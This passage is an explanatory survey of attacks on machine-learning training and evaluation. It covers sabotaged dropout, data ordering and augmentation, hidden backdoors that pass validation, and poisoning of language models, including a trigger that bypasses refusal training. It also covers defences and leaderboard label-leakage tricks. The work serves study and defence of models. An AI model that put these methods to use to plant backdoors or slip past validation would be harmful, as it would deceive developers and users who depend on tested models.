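Ordinary dropout with rate r sets each unit's output to zero with probability r and multiplies the remaining outputs by 1/(1 − r), so that their total stays about the same. The attacker still zeroes about the same share of outputs and scales the rest correctly, but changes how the units are selected. At the usual rate of 0.5, checking that about half the outputs are zero and the rest have doubled will not reveal the attack.

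The harm from non-random selection depends on what is dropped. When Yuan and colleagues always dropped the first half of the images in each batch, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 82.8% to 79.4%. When they instead dropped the units with the highest outputs, which carry much of the information that distinguishes the classes, accuracy fell to 12.1% on MNIST, 10.5% on CIFAR-10 and 1.0% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. These networks did little or no better than guessing. This version of the attack doesn't require the labels, but any accuracy test would expose the result. It also depends on a high dropout rate, and at a rate of 0.1 all three networks recovered much of their accuracy.

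An attacker who can see the labels can target one class. Suppose a tenth of the images in each batch belong to that class and the dropout rate is 0.5. The attacker drops every unit for those images, which accounts for 10% of the units across the batch, and drops units for the other images at a rate of 0.4/0.9, or 44%. The overall rate is still 50%, but the network learns nothing from the target class. This works as long as the class's share of the data is smaller than the dropout rate.

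A subtler version, which Yuan and colleagues call neuron separation, sets aside a tenth of the neurons in the dropout layer. The attacker drops these neurons for almost every training image, so they learn only from a few images of the target class (about six over the whole of training on MNIST and CIFAR-10). After training, all neurons are active, and the separated ones push every image slightly towards the target class. The network then identifies nearly all members of the class (high recall), but many of the images it assigns to the class do not belong there (low precision).

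| Attack | Data set | Overall accuracy | Target-class recall | Target-class precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the whole class | MNIST | 97.4% → 88.0% | 98.9% → 0.5% | – |
| Drop the whole class | CIFAR-10 | 82.8% → 74.4% | 84.5% → 0% | – |
| Drop the whole class | CIFAR-100 | 60.9% → 59.7% | 80.2% → 0% | – |
| Neuron separation | MNIST | 97.4% → 97.2% | 98.9% → 99.5% | 97.9% → 95.6% |
| Neuron separation | CIFAR-10 | 82.8% → 81.3% | 84.5% → 95.0% | 84.6% → 65.1% |
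| Neuron separation | CIFAR-100 | 60.9% → 61.2% | 80.2% → 98.0% | 81.7% → 47.1% |

On CIFAR-100, the target class was apples. The test set has 100 images of each class, so these percentages mean the unattacked network wrongly labelled about 18 other images as apples and the attacked network about 110. Those 110 are only about 1% of the 9,900 images that don't show apples, which is why overall accuracy did not fall. The loss of a whole class is almost as easy to miss when the class is rare. If 2% of the hospital's X-rays showed pneumonia, a classifier that never flagged it would be 98% accurate. Developers who compute precision and recall for every class on clean data would catch both attacks, though they could not tell from the scores whether the cause was sabotage, a bug or poor data.

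The neuron-separation figures are the best of five attacked runs, compared with the average of five runs without the attack. Yuan and colleagues defend this by arguing that an attacker can train several times and deliver the result that suits them best. A cloud company could do that, but someone who has tampered with a library gets whatever the victim's single run produces.

An attacker can also attempt neuron separation without labels, by grouping images that the network represents similarly and using ten from one group. In twelve CIFAR-10 runs, overall accuracy fell by 1.3 to 9.4 points, and the attacker could not choose which class was affected. In one run, the network became biased towards a class other than the most common one in the group.

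The effects were larger on CIFAR-100 than on MNIST, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that bigger models and data sets give the attacker more opportunity. The evidence for this is weak, because they tested three fairly small networks, trained for 5 to 20 epochs. They attacked only the last dropout layer before the output, and this kind of attack doesn't work on a network trained without dropout.

### Changing the order of the data

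Training algorithms take a small step after each batch, so the most recent examples have the most influence. For example, suppose an estimate starts at 1 and moves a tenth of the way towards each target. If 50 targets of 0 alternate with 50 targets of 2, the estimate stays near 1, but if all the zeros come first, it ends at 1.99.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, exploited this in neural networks. For N batches with losses L₁ to L_N and a learning rate η, the parameters after one epoch are approximately

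θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ ∇²Lⱼ ∇Lₖ.

The first sum doesn't depend on the order of the batches, but the second does, because it combines each batch with the ones before it. An attacker could try to choose the order that makes the second sum as harmful as possible, but that takes a lot of computation. Shumailov and colleagues instead sorted the data by loss, for example from lowest to highest.

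The attacker needs no labels of their own and no access to the victim's model. They can work from anywhere the data pass on their way to training, such as the sampling code, the operating system or the disk. During the first epoch they let the batches through, record them, and train a small substitute network on them. From the second epoch on, they sort the recorded data by the substitute's loss. This version of the attack needs a second epoch, so it would not work on a model trained in a single pass over its data, as large language models often are.

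The table gives the range of test accuracies for four sorting rules, with 32 examples per batch. AG News is a dataset of news articles for topic classification. In the rows marked "fresh", the attacker drew new batches and new random crops every epoch instead of replaying the recorded ones.

| What the attacker rearranged | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
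| Whole batches | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Whole batches, fresh | 89.4–90.3% | 72.4–74.9% | 90.1–91.0% |
| Examples between batches | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |
| Examples between batches, fresh | 10.6–35.2% | 56.6–62.4% | 49.7–88.5% |

Rearranging whole batches lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11 to 12 points when the attacker replayed the recorded data, but by barely one point with fresh batches. Most of the drop may therefore have come from the replay, which fixes the random crops and the make-up of each batch, rather than from the malicious order. Replaying the recorded batches in random order would show which was responsible. If it was mainly the replay, the attacker was in effect turning off data augmentation.

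Moving individual examples between batches did much more harm. On CIFAR-10 it kept the networks' accuracy close to chance in nearly every attacked epoch. The accuracies of 26% to 31% come from the first epoch, before the attack began. A client would reject such a model, so the attack is better suited to wasting computing time than to getting a faulty classifier deployed. When Shumailov and colleagues interfered only at epoch 10, some of the networks had still not fully recovered 90 epochs later.

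They also planted backdoors without altering any data, by selecting batches of genuine images that moved the parameters much as poisoned images would have.

### Malicious augmentation

Augmentation code already changes training images, so an attacker can use it to poison a data set that was clean when the developers inspected it. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) did this with code that rotated a random share of the images by 45 degrees and changed their labels to class 0. A CIFAR-10 network trained with this code classified 94.7% of clean images correctly, against 94.4% for one trained without the backdoor, and assigned every rotated image to class 0. Other transformations, such as blurring the image or inverting its colours, worked almost as well. Developers normally leave validation images unaugmented, so the validation score did not reveal the change.

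The attacker must control the augmentation code and, for this version of the attack, have permission to change labels. Many programs allow both because they wrap the augmentation around the whole data set. Rance and colleagues suggest that developers read the code of outside libraries or check the labels after augmentation. The label check works less well for CutMix, a standard method that pastes part of one image into another, because CutMix legitimately changes the label to match.

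They also built versions that leave the labels unchanged. In one, a neural network generates the additional training images, and the attacker trains it so that some images contain a trigger and show a different class from their label. The harmful behaviour is in the generator's parameters, so reading the code would not reveal it, but looking at the generated images might. Another version uses AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of an image. The attacker chooses the blending settings, which are supposed to be random, so that ordinary-looking images move the victim network's parameters in nearly the same direction as poisoned ones. Like the data-order attack, this version uses a substitute model to predict how the victim's network will respond.

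### Would a record of the random choices expose the attack?

Yuan and colleagues argue that a cloud company could deny a dropout attack, because honest dropout might have selected the same neurons by chance. This excuse would fail if the client had a reliable record of which neurons were dropped. In a layer of 512 neurons with a dropout rate of 0.5, for example, the chance that honest dropout drops every neuron for a given image is 1 in 2⁵¹². For a network like theirs, the record could be small. At one bit per neuron for each image, a 512-neuron layer trained on 45,000 images for 12 epochs would produce about 35 megabytes, although Yuan and colleagues consider such records too burdensome to keep.

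For large models, recording the seed, the starting number from which a program generates its random values, takes less storage than recording every random choice. An auditor can use the seed to recompute which neurons the code should have dropped and which examples should have come next. But an attacker who controls the training machine can record one seed and train with different random values. To detect this, the auditor would have to repeat part of the training and compare the resulting parameters, which works only if the software gives the same results each time.

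Yuan and colleagues propose cryptographic protection for the random numbers used in training. A verifiable random function produces a random-looking number and a proof that it came from a particular key and input, so the operator can't substitute a more convenient number later. Alternatively, a protected area of the processor can generate and sign the numbers. Either method lets the client check that the numbers are genuine, but the client still needs assurance that the training code used them. The client should also fix the key or seed in advance, since an operator who can choose it could try many and keep the model they like best.

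| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Would verified random numbers reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Biased dropout | Dropout code, plus labels to choose the target class | Yes, if someone compares them with the neurons the code actually dropped |
| Malicious data order | Sampling code, operating system or disk | Yes, if the record covers the examples that reached the model |
| Rotation with a changed label | Augmentation code and labels | No, because the random choices can be genuine |
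| Altered image generator | The generator's parameters | No, for the same reason |
| Chosen AugMix settings | Augmentation code that can store data between batches | Yes, if someone recomputes the settings from them |

Checking the data order requires a record of the images the training program received, not just those it requested. If the program requests image 4,017 and a compromised disk returns image 88, the list of requests will still look random. To detect the substitution, the program would have to compute a fingerprint of each image as it arrived and compare it with one the client made beforehand.

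## Why can a compromised model pass validation?

Average accuracy measures a model's behaviour only on the inputs in the validation sample. A model that misbehaves on other inputs can therefore score well even if the images are genuine and the labels and scoring code are correct. Attackers exploit this most directly with backdoors.

BadNets, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the standard example. The attacker pastes a small pattern, called the trigger, onto some training images and relabels them as a class of the attacker's choice. The network learns its normal task from the remaining images, but it also learns to assign anything with the trigger to the chosen class. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the attack on GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Poisoned images made up a third of the "keep right" class. The backdoored network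 classified 97.10% of clean test images correctly, against 97.55% for one trained on clean data, and it labelled 97.43% of other signs as "keep right" when they carried the trigger. Developers would hardly notice a difference of half a point, particularly with no clean version of the network for comparison. The attack was easier to notice on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 95.3% to 84.0% with the same share of poisoned images.

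### The chance of meeting a trigger

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a backdoor, and it sells customers advice on which digits of the requested amount to change so that the classifier approves the loan. A random sample of applications is unlikely to include one with the digits that trigger the backdoor, so the bank's test would probably miss it.

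How unlikely depends on the trigger's frequency. If a trigger occurs in a fraction q of inputs, n independent random tests all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of meeting it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q), or about 3/q when q is small.

| Trigger frequency | Chance of meeting it in 10,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
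|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% | about 3 million |

Even if the test set contains a triggered input, the testers may not notice the error it causes. A classifier that is 97% accurate makes about 90,000 ordinary mistakes on 3 million inputs, and the triggered input adds perhaps one more. If the model gets every triggered input wrong, its average accuracy falls by at most the fraction of inputs that contain the trigger, which is 0.0001 percentage points for a one-in-a-million trigger.

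The calculation also assumes that triggers turn up by chance. An attacker can choose one that practically never does, such as a random string of ten letters, and supply it once the model is in use. The attacker then controls how often the trigger appears. Random testing beforehand cannot predict that frequency, so developers would have to search for the trigger itself.

### How much poison a backdoor takes

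Missing a backdoor in testing would matter less if planting one required control of a large part of the training data. In earlier experiments on language models, researchers assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of that data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained versions of the two smallest sizes on half and on twice as many tokens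 per parameter.

Souly and colleagues scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and they took a rise of more than 50 as a sign of success.

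With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution of the poison by clean text.

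They found the same pattern in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 changed the number of poisoned examples needed very little. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and it scored about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned without poison.

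These behaviours are all simple, and the experiments do not establish that 250 documents could teach a model something more complicated, such as sabotaging a particular kind of software, or that the same number would suffice for models with far more than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted at this early stage survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They did find that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

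### Poison that weakens the model everywhere

A backdoored model fails on inputs that contain the trigger. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes an attack meant instead to make a model fragile in general, so that small disturbances after deployment cause errors. The attacker alters the training images but not their labels. In the main experiments, no pixel value changes by more than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255.

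When a disturbance h is added to an image x, the loss changes roughly as

loss(x + h) ≈ loss(x) + g·h + ½ hᵀHh,

where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the image. Ordinary validation measures only loss(x). Take an image with a single pixel, a gradient of zero and a loss of 0.1. If the curvature is 2, a disturbance of 0.1 raises the loss to 0.11. If the curvature is 200, the same disturbance raises it to 1.1, although the two models have identical validation losses.

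The attacker's program makes the poison by alternating between two steps. It trains a substitute network to do well on both the original and the altered images. Then it holds the network fixed and adjusts the alterations to keep the loss low while increasing the sum of the squared entries of H. Computing H takes about eight seconds for one CIFAR-10 image, so He and colleagues use an approximation that takes about eight milliseconds. They explain mathematically why sharp curvature makes a network fragile, but they rely on experiments, not proof, to show that a new network trained on the altered images will have a sharply curved loss.

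DeepFool, a standard attack on finished models, looks for the smallest disturbance to an image that changes the network's answer. The last column below gives the average size of the disturbances it found, as a percentage of the size of the image. A smaller value means a more fragile network. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of objects, and SVHN consists of photographed house numbers.

| Data and network | Accuracy, clean → poisoned | Smallest disturbance, clean → poisoned |
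|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18 | 72% → 72% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Tiny ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 74% → 73% | 0.24 → 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 89% → 75% | 1.19 → 0.32 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 95% → 88% | 5.39 → 1.10 |

The clean and poisoned networks had similar accuracy only on Tiny ImageNet, although He and colleagues describe their accuracies as almost the same. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned network lost 14 points, which would alert anyone who knew the network's normal accuracy. The most alarming evidence of harm also comes from CIFAR-10, the only data set on which they report tests with random noise. One type of noise lowered the clean VGG16 network from 89% to 80% and the poisoned one from 75% to 45%. On Tiny ImageNet, where the poison was well hidden, the evidence of fragility comes only from deliberate attacks and varies with the attack method. Against another standard attack, PGD, the smallest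 disturbance needed to fool ResNet18 fell only from 0.50 to 0.42.

Developers can look for this kind of damage by testing the model on noisy and deliberately altered copies of the validation images, provided they know how much accuracy an undamaged model would lose. Adversarial training repaired some of the damage in a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10, raising its DeepFool robustness score from 0.39 to 0.79, compared with 1.24 for a network trained on clean data. Penalising curvature directly during training raised the score to 1.54 but lowered accuracy from 76% to 71%.

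### What cryptography can hide

Searching for bad inputs works only if somebody can find them in a reasonable time. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a malicious trainer can make this infeasible. Their first method uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The trainer adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier and treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's answer. With the secret key, the trainer can slightly change any input so that it triggers the override.

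This backdoor can be added to any classifier if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ, so testing the model's answers will not reveal the backdoor. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones either. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the signature check stays hidden from someone who reads the model's code or parameters.

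The second method withstands such an inspection, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for simple networks. One is a random Fourier features network, which has a single hidden layer of cosine units. The trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random and fits only the output layer to the data. A malicious trainer does the same but draws the weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Adding the pattern to an input reverses the sign of every hidden unit's output, which reverses the classification. If certain problems about lattices (grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish these weights from honestly drawn ones, even with access to the whole network and its training data. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units assumes that a different statistical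 problem, sparse PCA, is hard.

Neither construction covers deep networks trained by adjusting every layer, which is how developers usually train them. The lattice-based backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the secret pattern by subtraction. This backdoor fails if the client supplies the random numbers for the weights and can verify that the trainer used them. Further training is a less reliable remedy, since a trainer can rebuild any network so that gradient descent does not change it, as Goldwasser and colleagues show. Averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of each input can neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, but the noise has to be larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and too much noise makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs.

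A trainer who controls the weights or the random numbers has more power than someone who can only contribute data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones and reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples installs the rule, then the rule can be learned from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can repeat the attacker's training and obtain a copy about as accurate as the backdoor itself. An attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

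Kaneko also reports experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the attacker's secret was a single position in the text, the attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the secret made the rule cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance. The result has limited practical use because the defender must already have examples that someone has correctly marked as triggered. It also does not cover attackers who design the poisoned inputs around a secret instead of relying on labels.

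### When the trusted reference set is poisoned

Developers who cannot find the trigger by testing often use defences that compare the model or its training data with a small trusted reference set. If they take this set from the validation data, an attacker who alters validation examples to influence the choice of model could also disable the defence. If all the data come from untrusted sources, such as the web, the reference set probably contains poisoned examples too. By the same formula as for meeting a trigger, if 1% of a collection is poisoned, a random sample of 100 examples has a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned example, and a sample of 1,000 almost always does.

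Zeng and colleagues measured how this affects five well-known defences. The frequency detector flags poisoned training images by their frequency patterns. MNTD uses a comparison of many clean and poisoned models to predict whether a finished model has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU reconstruct possible triggers and retrain the model to ignore them. MW-Net gives less weight to training examples that seem mislabelled.

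| Defence | Measure | Clean reference set | Contaminated set | Poisoned or mislabelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 3.11% | 1 of 100 |
| MNTD | Detection score (50% is guessing) | 99.92% | 62.78% | 10 of 1,000 |
| Neural Cleanse | Backdoor success (97.4% with no defence) | 18.83% | 62.67% | 30 of 1,000 |
| I-BAU | Backdoor success (97.4% with no defence) | 12.58% | 81.82% | 8 of 1,000 |
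| MW-Net | Test accuracy (69.99% with no defence) | 91.18% | 81.84% | 20 of 100 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that performance deteriorates dramatically with less than 1% of poison in the reference set, but only I-BAU was tested below 1% in these results. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at 1%, and Neural Cleanse failed at 3%. MW-Net still recovered more than half of the lost accuracy with 20% of its reference labels wrong. These results show that developers cannot assume that a mostly clean reference set is good enough. They do not show which defence tolerates the most contamination, because the experiments used different data sets and tested each defence at only one level.

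I-BAU and Neural Cleanse both paste the reconstructed trigger onto correctly labelled reference images, so that retraining breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's class. Zeng and colleagues suggest that I-BAU is more sensitive because it does this to fewer images, which a few poisoned images that reinforce the link can more easily outweigh.

Asking people to inspect the reference set would help against some attacks. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 experts from three data-labelling companies and gave each of them 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which 100 were poisoned. Overall, the experts wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean images. They missed about 11% of the poisoned images when the attack changed both the image and the label, as BadNets does. Removing everything they flagged would leave about 11 poisoned images among 829, or 1.3%, which is more than the share that disabled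 I-BAU. When the attack changed only the image, the experts missed over 86% of the poisoned images. The remaining set would be about 9.5% poisoned, down from 10%. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and inspectors might do better with larger ones.

### Finding clean examples in poisoned data

Zeng and colleagues' Meta-Sift method looks for a small clean subset within a poisoned dataset. Suppose 1,000 X-rays are labeled "healthy", but 100 of them show pneumonia and contain a trigger. A classifier trained on the 900 clean images will have a high loss on the other 100. If both parts contain a mix of clean and poisoned images, the loss will be lower. Meta-Sift therefore looks for the split that gives a model trained on one part the highest loss on the other.

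A high loss is not enough to identify the clean part, because a classifier trained on the 100 poisoned images would also do badly on the 900 clean ones. Zeng and colleagues therefore assume that poisoned examples are a minority in every class. Trying every division would take far too long, so a small network gives each image a weight between 0 and 1. The program trains a classifier on all the images for one epoch, then adjusts the weights in a second pass so that a classifier trained mainly on high-weight images has a high loss on low-weight ones. It repeats this with several classifiers, scores randomly cropped, rotated or blurred copies of each image, and keeps the images with the highest average weights.

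In tests of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, none of the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift selected for each attack were poisoned. I-BAU, using a reference set selected this way, reduced the success rate of BadNets on the traffic signs to 10.65%, slightly lower than with a randomly chosen clean set. Attackers who knew the method added noise to their poisoned images to raise their weights, but none of these images reached the top 1,000. On the traffic signs, Meta-Sift could select only about 5% of the images before its precision fell for the harder attacks. That many images are enough for a reference set but too few to train a good classifier.

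Meta-Sift's central assumption fails if most of a class is poisoned. Deferred poisoning and attacks that add a faint pattern to each class can alter every training image, leaving no clean subset for Meta-Sift to find.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start from a different assumption. Their defender has a very small set of examples that an expert has verified as clean or as poisoned. On CIFAR-10 they used two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images. A network trained on a separate data set, CIFAR-100, turns every image into a list of numbers. SAGE then calculates how similar each training image is to the 22 verified ones and estimates its probability of being poisoned as

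Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ),

where sⱼ is the similarity to verified image j, gⱼ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes the image if the result is at least 0.5. With τ = 13, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all twenty clean ones gets a score of 0.83, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.7, the score would be 0.27 and the image would stay.

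Han and colleagues first tested SAGE on attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen image without a trigger. In every CIFAR-10 setting, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and removed fewer than 1,000 images in total. The attacks then succeeded in at most one of 20 trials. With so few trials, even zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 14%. Backdoors were harder to remove. SAGE reduced the success rate of Narcissus, a backdoor attack that leaves labels unchanged, from 91% to 13%, but reduced that of Wicked-Blended only from 94% to 46%.

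SAGE needs only 22 examples, but finding the two poisoned ones may require inspecting many more. If 1% of the training images are poisoned, an expert who inspects them at random will have to examine 200 on average to find two, even if the expert recognises every poisoned image. The data-labelling experts mostly failed to recognise them when attackers had altered only the images. SAGE is therefore most useful after an incident, when investigators already have examples of the attack. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if a poisoned image is among the verified clean ones. They also did not test attackers who make their poisoned images unlike one another, so that two examples would be little help in identifying the rest.

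### Defences that need no clean data

Some defences avoid the problem of a contaminated reference set by looking for structure in the training data. Activation clustering divides the network's internal representations of each class into two groups and treats the smaller group as poison. SPECTRE removes the examples that deviate most from the rest of their class after a statistical rescaling. FLARE also looks for two groups, but it uses all the hidden layers and removes the group that is more stable by its measure. These defences depend on poisoned examples being separable from clean ones. Han and colleagues' results for two backdoors on CIFAR-10 show how much this separability varies.

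| Defence | Narcissus: attack success | Narcissus: accuracy | Wicked-BadNets: attack success | Wicked-BadNets: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 95.2% | 89.7% | 94.7% |
| Activation clustering | 4.3% | 90.2% | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| SPECTRE | 12.4% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 94.3% |
| FLARE | 4.5% | 53.6% | 7.0% | 55.1% |
| SAGE | 13.1% | 92.8% | 27.2% | 94.9% |

Activation clustering almost eliminated Narcissus without using any verified examples, doing better than SAGE, but had practically no effect on Wicked-BadNets. Developers who did not know which attack they faced could not tell which result to expect. The repaired model's clean accuracy would not help them, since it was higher for Wicked-BadNets, where the defence failed. FLARE suppressed both attacks, but the resulting classifier mislabelled almost half of the clean images.

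Other defences also remove a lot of clean data. EPIC drops training examples whose effect on the parameters is unlike that of other examples. It reduced the success rate of one version of Gradient Matching, an attack on a single chosen image, from 95% to 5%. However, it discarded about 20,000 of the 50,000 training images, and only about 60 of the discarded images were poisoned. Deep k-NN removes images whose labels disagree with those of similar images. It discarded only 225 images, including just 39 of the 500 poisoned ones, yet the attack's success rate still fell to 10%.

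That last result is hard to attribute to the defence. Removing 225 images from 50,000 should barely affect accuracy, but accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.1%. SAGE removed about 900 images in the same test, and accuracy fell by almost the same amount. The networks with and without a defence may have differed in some other way, such as how they were trained, which may also have weakened the attack. Retraining a network after removing 225 randomly chosen images would show how much of the improvement came from finding poison.

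## How can repeated submissions reveal a hidden test set?

An entrant in a machine-learning contest usually cannot alter data, code or models as the attackers in the previous sections did, but every score the entrant receives depends on the hidden labels and so reveals something about them. Suppose the hospital group runs a public contest in which it releases 4,000 X-rays without labels, and its website returns an accuracy score for any list of yes-or-no answers. An entrant can submit a list, change the answer for one image and submit again. If the score rises by 0.025 percentage points (one image in 4,000), the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. By repeating this for every image, the entrant can learn all the labels in 4,001 submissions without looking at an X-ray.

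Rounding scores to the nearest percentage point would hide most of these single changes, but it does not stop a faster attack.

### The boosting attack

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described a way to combine many random submissions into one that scores well. The version that is easiest to calculate has three steps:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Swap "yes" and "no" throughout every list that scored below 50%, so that a list with 49% accuracy becomes one with 51%.
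3. For each image, take the answer on which most of the lists agree.

With n hidden labels, the accuracy of a random list varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is 0.79 percentage points for n = 4,000. After step 2, every list is at or above 50%. A bell-curve variable lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations from its mean, so the average accuracy of the lists is now

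1/2 + 0.80 × 1/(2√n) = 1/2 + 0.40/√n,

or 50.6%. Now take a single image. Each list has this chance of being right about it, so the number of correct votes averages k/2 + 0.40k/√n, with a standard deviation of about √k/2. The average is therefore 0.80√(k/n) standard deviations above the k/2 votes needed for a majority. Near the centre of a bell curve, each standard deviation adds about 0.40 to the probability, so if k is well below n,

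reported accuracy ≈ 1/2 + 0.40 × 0.80√(k/n) = 1/2 + 0.32√(k/n).

For k = 400 and n = 4,000, that is about 60%. The entrant used no information from the images, so accuracy on new X-rays is still 50%.

When k is close to n, the straight-line approximation is slightly too high. The full bell curve gives 79% for k = n, which agrees with a simulation in Zheng's *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), where the reported accuracy on 1,000 labels rose to about 80% within 1,000 submissions. Blum and Hardt's original version discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them, which halves the number of votes, so 400 submissions would give about 57%. Blum and Hardt stated that the gain grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), and Hardt later published a proof in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017).

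The attack still works when scores are rounded because it requires only a rough indication of which lists did better than chance. Blum and Hardt's result holds when the reported scores are off by up to 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Contest organisers who rounded that coarsely could not tell most of the leading entrants apart.

An entrant with a real classifier could use the same trick on difficult images. Suppose the classifier is unsure about 400 of the 4,000 images and gets only half of those right. The entrant keeps the other 3,600 answers fixed, submits 400 lists with random answers for the difficult images, reverses those answers in the lists that score below average, and takes the most common answer for each image. About 79% of the answers for the difficult images would then be right, which adds 2.9 percentage points to the reported accuracy without improving the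 classifier. Much smaller gains can matter. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) reports that the top two entrants in KDD Cup 2015, a data-mining contest, were 0.0003 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What log-loss and AUC reveal

Accuracy on 4,000 images can take only 4,001 values, so one score carries at most 12 bits of information. If the labels are as unpredictable as coin flips, no method can guarantee recovering all of them in fewer than 334 submissions. Scores that can take more values may reveal more per submission.

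Log-loss, another name for the cross-entropy loss described earlier, is especially revealing because entrants can choose the probabilities they submit so that each possible combination of labels produces a different score. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, gives an example with two images and three classes. The entrant gives the first two classes probabilities of e⁻² and e⁻¹ for the first image and e⁻⁸ and e⁻⁴ for the second, with the remainder going to the third class. If the average loss is 3, the total is 6. Only one combination of labels gives that total, so the first image must belong to the first class (a loss of 2) and the second image to the second class (a loss of 4).

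Whitehill tried this in a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a competition website, in which entrants had to sort cervical scans into three categories. In the first stage, the site reported log-loss on all 512 test images and allowed five submissions a day. For most of the attack, he worked out six labels at a time:

1. For images whose labels he already knew, he submitted the right answer, which added almost nothing to the loss.
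2. For images he had not reached yet, he gave each class a probability of 1/3. Each of these adds ln 3 to the total, whatever its label.
3. For the six images he was testing, he used specially chosen probabilities.

After subtracting the known parts of the loss, he compared the remainder with the loss that each of the 729 possible combinations of six labels would produce. He recovered all 512 labels in 98 rounds without training a classifier. His log-loss of 0.00000 tied him with several others for fourth place among 848 entrants.

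Testing more images at once becomes difficult because the number of possible label combinations triples with each image. Contest sites typically reject probabilities below about 10⁻¹⁵, which limits the loss on an image to 34.5, so more combinations have to fit into the same range of losses. Whitehill could not find probabilities for seven images that kept the combinations' losses far enough apart.

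He also simulated a contest that scored only 512 of 2,048 images, always the same ones, without revealing which. The attacker had to work out each image's label and whether that image counted toward the score. Guessing would get a third of the labels right.

| Decimal places in the reported log-loss | Labels inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% |
| 3 | 59.4% |
| 4 | 78.7% |
| 5 | 93.6% |

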